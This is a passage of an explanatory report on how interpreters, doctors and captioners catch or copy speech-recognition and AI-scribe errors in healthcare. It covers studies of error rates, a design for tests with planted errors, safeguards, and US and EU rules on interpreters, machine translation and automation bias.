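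The National Academy of Medicine's *Language Interpretation and Translation* cites a notorious case of an 18-year-old who had collapsed in Florida. When taking his medical history, hospital staff understood the Spanish word "intoxicado" as "intoxicated", but it can also mean sick from something one has eaten. They treated him for a drug overdose when he had a brain haemorrhage, and the delay left him quadriplegic. A live transcript might not have helped, because a reader could still have misunderstood a correctly transcribed "intoxicado".

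### How often errors matter

A later study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012), examined recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them could have clinical consequences.

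| Who interpreted | Visits | Errors with potential consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Ad hoc interpreter, such as a relative or an untrained member of staff | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less, and only 2% of their errors could have had consequences, compared with 12%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially harmful error in every four visits for the well-trained group and four in every visit for the rest. Years of experience made no significant difference.

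The Surrey trainees may therefore differ from qualified medical interpreters in more than how many errors they make. A trained medical interpreter might confirm every dose, and so catch "60 minutes" even after reading it aloud. Nobody has yet tested this with faulty transcripts.

Omissions are the most common error even among professionals. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* gives their share in the 2012 study as 41.9%. A transcript could plausibly reduce such errors. Medical Xpress' *Trained medical interpreters can reduce errors in care* (2015) summarised another study of professional and ad hoc interpreters, in which clinically significant errors were less likely with professionals, whether they were in the room or on video. Professionals therefore seem to keep their advantage when they work by video, as the Surrey trainees did.

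Estimates of the share of errors that matter vary widely. Flores and colleagues put it at 63% in 2003 and 18% in 2012. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* reports that raters considered about half of the errors important in an emergency department where relatives interpreted. The researchers there suspect that the mix of ad hoc interpreters explains the discrepancy. The estimates must also depend on judgement, since raters have to imagine what an error might lead to.

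These studies measured potential harm, and many of the errors probably cause none because a pharmacist, a nurse or the patient notices them. Evidence of actual harm is less specific. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites a study of six hospitals in which patients with limited English were more likely than English speakers to suffer physical harm when something went wrong. The study covered every kind of medical mishap, so it doesn't show how many began with an interpreting error.

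### How an average score can hide a wrong dose

The mean scores in the Surrey pilot show that the trainees lost fewer points with a full transcript. They cannot show whether patients were safer. Suppose a trainee's interpretation runs to 1,000 words and loses 34 points without a transcript, the average in the pilot. With the transcript, the trainee avoids errors worth 23 points but copies one wrong dose, which costs a point. The new penalty is

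34 − 23 + 1 = 12 points.

The score rises from 96.6% to 98.8%, the same improvement as in the pilot, but the patient now has a wrong dose that the interpreter might have got right by ear. If the interpreter had not copied that dose, the score would have been 98.9%.

The NTR weights do not solve this problem, because they measure an error's effect on the audience's understanding of a programme, not on someone's health. The next table applies the published definitions to the examples from the pilot. The grades are illustrative, because Tan and colleagues do not publish a grade for each example.

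| Error | Probable grade | Why | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg becomes 60 minutes | Major | The patient can tell that something is wrong | The patient does not know the dose |
| No oedema becomes no allergies | Critical | False but believable | The patient thinks the doctor has ruled out allergies |
| Heart failure left out | Major | A whole piece of information is missing | The patient does not know about a serious illness |
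| Poorly controlled diabetes becomes well controlled | Critical | False but believable | The patient sees no reason to change anything |

On these grades, leaving out heart failure loses half a point, the same as leaving out a major but medically trivial remark. An assessor who applied the definition of a critical error literally could deduct more for the invented "some checks" than for the missing diagnosis. Tan and colleagues concluded that the model may need changes before it suits healthcare. Similarly, the first stage of the legal project is to develop an assessment method that takes speech recognition into account, according to the University of Surrey's profile page *Wangyi Tang*.

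Other researchers have counted only the errors that could matter instead of using averages. IMIA, an association of medical interpreters, describes a comparison in which Gany and colleagues counted potential medical errors of at least moderate clinical significance. The rate was 12 times higher with other ways of interpreting than with remote simultaneous interpreting. This kind of count would include a wrong dose copied from a transcript, which barely affects an NTR score. Researchers would also need a record of what was on the interpreter's screen to tell whether the transcript caused the error.

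## Error reproduction by clinicians, captioners and other transcript users

Researchers studying medical dictation can compare the audio, the recogniser's text and the signed note, and count the errors that people failed to correct. Studies of live captioning allow similar comparisons, but studies of interpreters mostly lack the records needed. Both tasks differ somewhat from interpreting, but they show how well people catch recognition errors when they have more time or when checking is their only job.

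### Dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 doctors at two American healthcare organisations. A professional transcriptionist corrected the recogniser's text and returned it to the doctor, who checked and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared the text at all three stages with it. Errors fell from 7.4 per 100 words in the recogniser's text to 0.4 after the transcriptionist's corrections and 0.3 in the signed note.

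| Type of error | Recogniser's text | After the transcriptionist | Signed note | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 | 4.0% |
| Clinically significant | 468 | 41 | 21 | 4.5% |
| Numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 | 4.7% |
| Medication names and doses | 186 | 15 | 6 | 3.2% |
| Diagnoses | 175 | 21 | 18 | 10.3% |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 | 4.7% |
| Nonsense in place of the right words | 574 | 31 | 12 | 2.1% |

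The rows overlap because a wrong dose can count as both a number error and a medication error. The shares are net figures because people added a few mistakes of their own, such as a transcriptionist's "hom" for "him".

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors. The doctors removed only 29% of the rest, including about half of the clinically significant ones. The remaining errors were harder to find because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy ones. The transcriptionists could also replay the recording, while the doctors probably relied on memory and typically signed about a day after the text came back.

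Transcriptionists corrected wrong numbers about as well as nonsense, leaving 5–6% of each uncorrected. The doctors then reduced the nonsense errors from 31 to 12, but the wrong numbers only from 12 to 10. This would fit if people need the audio to catch a wrong number but can catch nonsense with common sense alone. However, the counts are small, and the doctors removed nine of the 15 remaining medication errors, perhaps because they knew what they had prescribed.

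Everybody missed an error in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor dictated a dose every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed". Another signed note still had "grown mass" for "groin mass". Sixteen signed notes contained the question marks that transcriptionists use for words they cannot make out, so some doctors evidently signed without reading closely.

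Reviewers still use these figures to judge newer tools. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, write that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These numbers match the share of notes with such an error in the 2016 dictations before the transcriptionist's review (63.6%) and after the doctor's (7.8%). The doctors' own review cut the share only from 14.7% to 7.8%, so the drop from 63.6% is poor evidence that doctors alone catch a recogniser's mistakes.

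Measured accuracy can be too high when software counts only the errors that users correct. *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vase, 2025) describes a Danish hospital where the official accuracy figure started at 100% and fell each time a clinician corrected a word, so uncorrected errors counted as correct. A medical secretary said that 97% might only mean that a doctor made few corrections. Three clinicians who did correct their text changed 5.4–7.5% of the words, which implies lower accuracy than the 95% or more that the developer reported for the department.

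### Drafts from AI scribes

AI scribes do more than dictation software. They record the whole consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the 565 drafts for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the drafts, at least one error withstood this test. One of the authors, a doctor, checked 21 of the confirmed errors and agreed with 20. These are some of the main groups:

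| Error in the draft | Confirmed findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at a time became 500 mg, half the dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a cancer drug |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | The note gave advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | The note of a telephone call described a physical examination |
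| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing (ECG) still to be arranged appeared as done that day |
| Symptoms wrongly denied | 16 | Swollen, red knees became a denial of swelling and redness |

The search often found the same error more than once, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 separate errors. The scribes also had no patient records, which would usually supply the patient's name and sex in a real clinic.

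In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the draft listed an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so the invented allergy could have kept the patient from getting an important treatment. A doctor who had also missed the answer would have had no reason to reject the entry.

The error counts depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of the drafts, an AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Anyone who compares drafts with signed notes would therefore have to judge both by the same standard.

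The most important figure here, a count of the errors left in signed notes, seems to be missing. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that the published evidence does not show whether clinicians catch AI scribes' errors. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) also consider the safety of these tools an open question in *AI Scribes*.

Clinicians catch some of the errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Of these, 27.3% changed medication details and 8.8% changed names or other personal details. One clinician, for example, changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), medication errors made up 18.5% of clinicians' safety-related feedback. But edits and feedback can't show how many errors went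 unnoticed.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough estimate of how many notes keep a potentially serious error because nobody edited the draft. Doctors at the University of California, Davis assessed 356 drafts and reported such an error in 5.3% of them. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data completely unchanged. If the unchanged notes had these errors as often as the assessed drafts, the estimate would be about eight in every 1,000 notes. The true figure could be lower, because doctors had more reason to leave a correct draft alone, or higher, because they could also miss errors in the notes they edited.

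In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors each wrote a discharge note using an AI draft that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five removed the false treatment, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One error and six doctors are far too few to estimate how often doctors leave such errors in, but a larger test of this type could provide an estimate.

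Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, suggest that doctors may find omissions harder to spot than false statements because they have to remember what is missing. They found 127 errors in 44 drafts from two AI scribes, and omissions made up 83% of the errors with one product and 54% with the other. Not every omission matters, however. In the emergency department test, doctors who wrote their notes without AI left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases.

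False statements also vary in how easy they are to notice. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). A doctor who read that would be unlikely to sign it. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg, an error a reader could easily miss.

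### AI notes of interpreted consultations

An AI scribe's note may not reveal an interpreter's mistake to the doctor. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two AI scribes on five scripted consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. The recordings included both the original speech and the interpretation, but one scribe reproduced 11 of the errors in its notes and the other reproduced 12.

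The result depended on whose words the interpreter got wrong. When the words were the patient's, one scribe repeated eight of ten errors and the other repeated all ten. The doctor would have heard the same wrong version from the interpreter, so the note would have seemed right.

Of the ten errors in interpreting the doctor's words, one scribe repeated only three and the other only two. In one case, the doctor recommended Tylenol every six hours, the interpreter told the patient every four, and both scribes recorded six. The doctor would have found nothing wrong with either note, although the interpreter's instruction meant six doses a day instead of four.

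These interpreter errors came from a script, not from a faulty live transcript. But if an interpreter read a wrong dose from the screen, a scribe's note could hide the error in the same way, by recording the dose the doctor said.

### Correcting captions live

People who correct live captions have to keep up with the speaker, as simultaneous interpreters do. For *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 20 groups of three people to correct the transcript of a ten-minute German video as it played. The participants were native speakers, and most were computer science students. The narrator spoke clearly, and the participants only had to correct wrong words.

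On average, groups of three reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, so about two thirds of the errors remained. In a video of 1,381 words, a group removed about 43 of 128 errors, or roughly four a minute. Some groups divided the text among themselves. In others, one or two members heard the audio 10 or 20 seconds late, which gave the group a second chance to catch errors. None of these arrangements made a significant difference, though with only five groups for each, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

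Correcting the text also made the video harder to follow. The correctors answered an average of 4 questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched. They also found the task much more demanding, and 22 said they had concentrated on finding errors instead of on the content. Interpreters who searched the transcript for errors would risk missing the meaning they have to translate.

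A word error rate does not show which errors the correctors missed. Earlier research cited by Kuhn and colleagues found that people tend to correct the errors that affect comprehension most, so the remaining errors may be less harmful than average. Correctors would be less likely to fix wrong numbers that are plausible, because these do not disturb comprehension.

They also cite a 30% word error rate as the limit below which correcting a transcript takes less work than typing a new one. This limit concerns efficiency, not safety, and viewers want much more accurate captions. In focus groups, deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated captions with about 2% or 5% of the words wrong as significantly more understandable than captions with about 10% wrong. The limit has little relevance to interpreters, because they can work by ear when a transcript is bad.

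### Respeaking and machine translation

Respeakers, like the students Chen and Kruger trained, repeat a speaker's words into speech recognition software, so they do not start from a faulty transcript. In *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking*, Korybski, Davitti and colleagues (2022) put the resulting text through machine translation and compared the output with the work of interpreters at the European Parliament, using three English speeches and six target languages.

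The two methods were similarly accurate and complete. But the comparison gave respeaking an advantage, because four professionals respoke the speeches and the researchers used only the best set of texts, which scored 99.2% for accuracy. Three speeches are also too few to show that the methods are equally good in general.

An error in the respoken text is unlikely to be corrected later. If the software writes "fifty" when the respeaker says "fifteen", the translation will almost certainly contain the same error, because the translation software has no access to the sound. Only the respeaker can catch it, and by then they are repeating the next sentence. An interpreter with a live transcript can still compare the text with the speech just before speaking. Respeakers also have an advantage, since they hear each number before any text of it exists.

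### When wrong text changes what people hear

People may fail to correct a wrong word because they overlook it or run out of time, but the text may also affect what they hear. Someone who reads "fifty" while listening to an unclear "fifteen" may hear "fifty". Replaying the recording would then help less than expected.

The captioning experiment cannot separate these causes. The correctors heard the speaker and saw the faulty text at about the same time, so they may have misheard some of the words they left uncorrected and not reached others.

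The same effect could have led Zhou and colleagues to undercount errors. Their team made the reference transcripts by listening to the recordings while reading the transcriptionists' versions. If a wrong word in one of those versions sounded right to them, they would have put it in the reference and not counted it as an error. They replayed the audio at different speeds and checked patients' records, which should have limited the problem.

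Researchers can isolate the effect of the text by playing the same unclear recordings to three groups, one with no text, one with the correct text and one with a similar-sounding wrong text. If the third group writes down the wrong words more often than the first, the text has changed what people hear, or at least what they remember hearing. For simultaneous interpreters, the change in memory is probably the greater risk, because they usually read a word several seconds after hearing it.

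### Which findings apply to interpreters

The tasks differ in how much time and information people have to catch an error.

| Task | Time to check | Access to the sound | Knowledge of the content | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionist correcting a dictated note | Minutes or hours | Can replay it | Knows medical language but not the patient | Yes |
| Doctor checking a dictated note or AI draft | Hours or days | Mostly memory, as some scribes delete the recording | Was at the consultation | Yes |
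| Live caption corrector | Seconds | Hears it once | Often little | Yes, if someone saves the captions |
| Respeaker | Seconds | Hears it once, while talking | Often little | Yes, if someone saves the text |
| Simultaneous interpreter | Seconds | Hears it once, while talking | Varies | Usually none |
| Consecutive interpreter in a clinic | The length of a turn | Hears it once but can ask for a repeat | Varies | Usually none of the interpretation |

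The 4% of errors left in dictated notes is a poor guide to interpreting, because interpreters can't replay the speech or come back to the text an hour later. Live captions, where two thirds of errors were left, are corrected under time pressure more like an interpreter's. But that figure isn't a reproduction rate either, because a caption error remains unless someone corrects it, whereas an interpreter passes on an error only by saying it. On the other hand, the caption correctors did not have to translate.

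Interpreters may miss the same kinds of errors as other transcript users. Doctors removed nonsense more readily than wrong numbers. Similarly, the interpreters in Szilas's study did not copy garbled terms, but one in Bereznaya's study read out a believable but wrong "0.45". Omissions are also hard to notice, which fits Frittella's pilot, where interpreters nearly always left out what the tool failed to display.

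Error reproduction probably also varies between individuals. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation must reflect writing style, but it suggests that a hospital cannot assume every reader checks equally carefully. Interpreters also vary widely in how much of a transcript they read.

Knowing the content should help people catch errors, which gives doctors a clear advantage over interpreters. A doctor who prescribed 15 mg may still remember the dose the next day, whereas an interpreter hears it for the first time and has seconds to translate it. A wrong dose in a note also remains there for a nurse or pharmacist to question. If an interpreter says the wrong dose, the patient may take it that evening, and nobody can check what the interpreter said unless someone recorded the consultation.

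## Testing and assuring interpreters' work with speech recognition

An interpreter who reads a speech recogniser's transcript can repeat its errors, so testing the software and the interpreter separately does not show how well they work together. Because such an interpreter is not an independent check on the software, even a trained one may protect patients from its mistakes less than a hospital assumes.

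### Why the interpreter is not an independent check

Let e be the share of items that are wrong on the screen and m the share that the interpreter gets wrong without a screen. If the software and the interpreter fail independently, the chance that both get an item wrong is

e × m.

Defrancq and Fantinuoli's live recogniser got 4% of the displayed numbers wrong, and Desmet and colleagues cite an 18% error rate for interpreters at the European Parliament. At these rates, about 0.7% of numbers would be wrong on the screen and not be caught by the interpreter.

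Poor audio is one reason to expect the recogniser and the interpreter to get the same numbers wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose a tenth of the numbers fall in noisy passages, where the recogniser gets 31% wrong and the interpreter 63%, and the rates elsewhere are 1% and 13%. The overall error rates are then 4% and 18%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.7% of the numbers. In this example both fail on 2.1%, almost three times as many, even if the interpreter never looks at the screen.

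An interpreter who hears "fifteen" but sees "fifty" on the screen is more likely to get the number wrong than one who only hears it, so m no longer applies to items that are wrong in the transcript. In the experiment by Chmiel and colleagues, interpreters got about 75% of the mismatched items wrong when only the spoken version counted as correct. At that rate, 3% of all numbers would be wrong both on the screen and in the interpretation, four times the estimate that treats the two errors as independent.

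A better microphone would reduce errors caused by bad audio but do little to stop interpreters from copying wrong numbers off the screen. Interpreters are less likely to copy a wrong number if they write down what they heard before looking at the screen, but bad audio can still cause errors.

Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, argues that comparing workflows is often more useful than comparing AI with humans. The review cites evidence that written medical translations produced by AI and corrected by a professional can match or beat professional translation alone and take much less time. That result is a poor guide to interpreting, because a translator can reread the original as often as necessary.

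### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to measure interpreters' dependence on a transcript is to plant known errors in it and see what the interpreters do with them. Researchers would have to use recorded speeches or consultations with actors, because planting a wrong dose in a real consultation would endanger the patient.

Each test item needs three versions, with the right text on the screen, the wrong text or no text. Every interpreter should interpret each item only once, and the versions should rotate among interpreters so that every item is tested under all three conditions. A difference between conditions then cannot come from one speech being harder. The order should also vary, so that practice and tiredness do not distort the comparison.

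The planted errors should cover numbers, units, names, terms and small words such as "not", and range from harmless to dangerous. They should also resemble real recogniser errors. Researchers could run the recogniser on noisy copies of the same recordings and choose from its mistakes, instead of inventing numbers that sound nothing like the speech. Some items should be missing from the screen.

The next table shows how the results might look for 100 items in each condition. The figures are invented.

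| What the listener hears | No text | Right text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right item | 70 | 88 | 45 |
| The planted error | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Some other wrong item | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Nothing | 20 | 9 | 8 |

The reproduction rate here is 40%. Two interpretations contain the planted error when no text is displayed, because the interpreter misheard the speaker in the same way as the software, so the display accounts for about 38 of the 40. Total errors rise by only 25, from 30 to 55, because some of the interpreters who copied the error would otherwise have left the item out or made a different mistake.

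Induced errors are harder to count. In the table, omissions and other wrong items fall from 28 without text to 15 with the wrong text, but the text may still have induced some of those 15, by throwing some interpreters off while it gave others something to copy. Garbled text that nobody would repeat, such as "congested portfolio", allows a cleaner measurement. If interpreters leave out the heart failure more often with that text than with none, the extra omissions are induced errors. Scoring should also include the following sentence, as Prandi's did, since an interpreter who puzzles over one item may miss the next.

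In a test of medical interpreting, a doctor or pharmacist should judge what each error could do to the patient, without knowing which display the interpreter had. Researchers should report the number of wrong doses and missed allergies separately from any average score. If the interpreter asks the doctor to repeat a number and then gets it right, that counts as a success, but researchers should record how long it took.

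Participants need to know that the text may contain mistakes, as users of a real tool would, but not how many or where. If wrong items are much more common than in normal use, interpreters will probably become suspicious and copy less than they would at work.

### How many wrong items a test needs

A small test in which nobody copies an error is weak evidence that interpreters rarely copy errors. If interpreters copy a share r of wrong items, the chance of seeing no copies among n independent items is (1 − r)^n. With r at 5% and n at 59, this chance is 4.8%, so zero copies in 59 wrong items shows, with 95% confidence, that the copying rate is below 5%.

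If the errors come from a real recogniser, most displayed items are correct and do not count towards the 59. The last column assumes that 4% are wrong.

| Upper limit on the reproduction rate | Wrong items needed, with no copies | Displayed items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 725 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,475 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,475 |

The 5% limit requires 59 wrong items if interpreters copy none of them, and 93 if they copy one. At the recogniser's 4% error rate, getting 59 wrong items means displaying 1,475 items. Bereznaya's five-minute speech was dense, with 36 numbers, and it would still take about 41 such interpretations, or nearly three and a half hours, to reach that total. Planting errors in 10% of the items would cut the total to 590, but could make the interpreters warier.

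These numbers assume independent items, but items from one interpreter are not independent. In Bereznaya's study, one interpreter followed the screen on all three misleading amounts and another on none. If every interpreter either always or never copied, 59 items from one person would provide no more information than one item. A common correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of wrong items per interpreter and ρ measures how alike one interpreter's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). With ten wrong items each and a ρ of 0.2, the test needs about 165 wrong items, or 17 interpreters. The value of ρ for interpreters is unknown, so a first study should use many interpreters and few wrong items for each.

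A limit for numbers does not apply to names or terms, which need their own samples. A rate below 5% also does not by itself make a tool safe. If 4% of doses on the screen are wrong and interpreters copy 5% of those errors, one dose in 500 reaches a patient as a copied error. An interpreter who handles 20 doses a day would pass on one such error about every 25 working days.

### Safeguards

Developers and employers could try to show interpreters fewer errors on screen, make interpreters more likely to doubt the errors that do appear, or give someone a second chance to catch them. No published study seems to compare how many errors interpreters copy with and without these safeguards, so the evidence for all of them is indirect.

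| Safeguard | Nearest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the recogniser a glossary | Wrong terms fell from 13 to 6 out of 119 in Fantinuoli's test of the software alone | Preparation, and listed words that nobody said |
| Hiding uncertain items | Interpreters left out undisplayed items in 14 of 15 cases in Frittella's pilot | Omissions |
| Marking uncertain items | Apparently none with interpreters | Attention, and more trust in unmarked errors |
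| Training with planted errors | Training did not reliably prevent automation bias in other jobs | Time, and perhaps less use of correct text |
| Replaying the audio | Transcriptionists, who could replay it, removed 94% of errors from dictated notes | Several seconds each time, and a recording |
| A second interpreter | Students made about as many number errors with a boothmate as with a tool | A second fee |
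| Reading doses and names back to the speaker | Apparently none with interpreters using a transcript | A few seconds per item |

A glossary is the easiest measure to justify because it prevents errors before they can mislead anyone. But it does little for numbers, and a more accurate transcript may make interpreters less watchful. If half as many errors appeared on the screen but interpreters copied twice the share of them, they would still copy the same number of errors.

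Marking uncertain numbers works only if the software assigns low confidence to its errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, and the software marks 24 of them as uncertain, along with 48 correct ones. Two thirds of the marks are false alarms, and 16 wrong numbers have no mark. If interpreters copied 40% of the wrong numbers before marking was introduced, they copied 16. If they now copy 10% of the marked wrong numbers and 85% of the unmarked ones, they still copy 16. A test should therefore count unmarked errors separately. Hiding the uncertain numbers instead of marking them would leave the 16 unmarked errors on the screen and remove the 48 correct numbers.

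Training with planted errors would at least show interpreters how convincing a wrong transcript can look. But even an interpreter who has been warned about errors cannot check the transcript against a sound they have forgotten. Trainers would need to measure how often trainees reject correct text as well as how often they copy errors, because trainees can avoid copying errors by ignoring the screen.

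A replay lets the interpreter hear a doubtful item again. This suits consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter can listen before starting, but in simultaneous interpreting the speaker would carry on during the replay. Interpreters should probably listen before they reread the item, since seeing "fifty", for example, may change what they hear. If the recording is poor, a replay may not resolve the doubt.

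A second interpreter helps most when they do not see the transcript. With the figures used earlier, a colleague who only listens would hear about 82% of numbers correctly, and the same share of those the first interpreter copied wrongly, if the two interpreters' errors are independent. A colleague who reads the same screen might get only 25% of the wrongly displayed numbers right. Both figures are optimistic for noisy passages because these are hard for everyone, and a colleague who notices an error still has to alert the first interpreter in time.

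Reading the dose back to the doctor looks like the best safeguard against dose errors in a clinic, because the doctor knows which dose they meant. The interpreter has to read back exactly what they are about to tell the patient. If they ask the doctor "fifteen milligrams?" from memory and then tell the patient "fifty" from the screen, the check has failed. Saying the digits, "one five" or "five zero", would prevent the doctor from confusing the two numbers when they hear the question. The interpreter can spell names. A doctor in a hurry may still agree without listening. Reading back is mainly a solution for consultations, because conference interpreters can hardly ever interrupt.

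Some language professionals instead monitor live transcripts during consultations, correcting errors and stepping in when the software misrepresents what someone said, according to Hochberg's 2026 conference abstract, *AI-mediated speech-to-text usage in multilingual healthcare encounters*. The abstract gives no figures for how many errors they catch. In the captioning experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, people who only had to correct the text missed about two thirds of the errors, so an interpreter who also had to edit the transcript would probably do both jobs worse.

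### US rules on interpreters and machine translation

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The main language rules are in *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the government's online collection of regulations (eCFR). As of July 2026, healthcare organisations had to offer a qualified interpreter free of charge whenever the law required interpreting.

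The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces these rules. Its definition of a qualified interpreter, as quoted in HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), includes the ability to interpret accurately "without changes, omissions, or additions". Turning 15 mg into 50 mg is a change, whatever caused it. But the definition includes no test of how well an interpreter works with a live transcript.

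A separate rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. Whether this applies to an interpreter's screen probably depends on what the screen shows. The rule would not seem to cover an English transcript of an English-speaking doctor, since that is not a translation, although a wrong dose in it can do just as much harm. It is more likely to cover translated subtitles. The Office for Civil Rights describes machine translation as text-based, but Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that the department's rule document also mentions audio input and output.

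If the rule covers live subtitles, it is hard to see how anyone could comply, because the regulation requires a translator to review the text and the interpreter has only a few seconds with it. Nguyen (2026), writing for the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, says an interpreter may also do the review, but the regulation mentions only a translator. Nguyen concludes that the federal rules neither clearly include nor clearly exclude AI.

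In emergencies, the Office for Civil Rights accepts a review of the translation "as soon as practicable" afterwards. A later review can correct a document, but a patient who heard the wrong dose may already have taken it. The office also wants organisations to warn patients that unreviewed translations may contain errors, but its letter is only advice on how it reads the law.

Two recent changes left the language rules in place. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 Section 1557 regulations on gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintentional discrimination under its regulations for a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so patients with limited English lost a related ground for complaint. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for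 older people, points out that this change affects only Title VI.

State rules mostly concern disclosure and human review. According to Nguyen, Texas requires healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI in services or treatment, and California requires AI communications to carry a disclaimer if no human has reviewed them. A California bill pending in May 2026 would exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. A human interpreter who reads out a wrong dose from a transcript would presumably still qualify, because the bill treats the human's involvement as the safeguard.

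### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency and can ignore or override the output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The article applies only to high-risk systems, and a live transcript for a medical interpreter is probably not one. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. It covers eight areas, including law enforcement, migration and essential services, but not healthcare as such.

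Some interpreting jobs come closer to the high-risk list, which includes systems that assess emergency calls, help authorities examine asylum applications or assist judges. A recogniser that only gives an interpreter a transcript at an asylum interview may still fall outside the list. But under the draft guidelines, several systems count as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A recogniser that also supplied text to a tool for assessing asylum claims could therefore become part of a high-risk system.

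A transcript tool could also qualify as part of a medical device. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments in July 2026 narrowed this route to high-risk status, so that functions that merely assist users are not automatically high-risk if their failure poses no danger to health or safety. A wrong dose in a transcript does pose a danger, so this exception might not help the maker of a medical transcript tool. The exception matters only if the tool is part of a regulated product, which ordinary meeting software with captions is not.

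Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, because human oversight is already an obligation for high-risk systems. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to an independent check than one interpreter reading a transcript, but the Act requires it only for remote biometric identification.

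None of these high-risk obligations applied yet in late 2026. They start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

Raising awareness of automation bias may also be the wrong goal. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In interpreting, for example, fast speech and noisy audio, which the software's maker does not control, make interpreters depend on the text. Even an interpreter who is fully aware of the bias may then have only the text to rely on.

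### Professional standards and responsibility

ISO 21998, the international standard for healthcare interpreting services (2020), and the standards of practice from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care in the United States (2005) both predate most of the experiments with live transcripts. The American standards call for interpreters to correct their own mistakes, but an interpreter who says a wrong number and sees the same number on the screen has no reason to suspect a mistake.

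Briva-Iglesias recommends that healthcare organisations plan for failure, with monitoring, audits, incident reports and clear roles. The review also warns that AI tools can shift responsibility between clinicians, interpreters and health systems. In a clinic with live transcripts, the hospital may choose the tool, an agency may supply the interpreter, and the developer may change the recogniser without telling either of them.

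Section 1557 makes the healthcare organisation responsible for providing accurate language services. The organisation could reasonably test the tool with interpreters, repeat the test after major updates and decide which items need to be read back. Interpreters should remain free to switch the display off, and should ask about any dose they did not hear clearly. Blaming interpreters for every copied error would be unfair if their employer required them to use a display that left no time for checking.

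### Consent and logging

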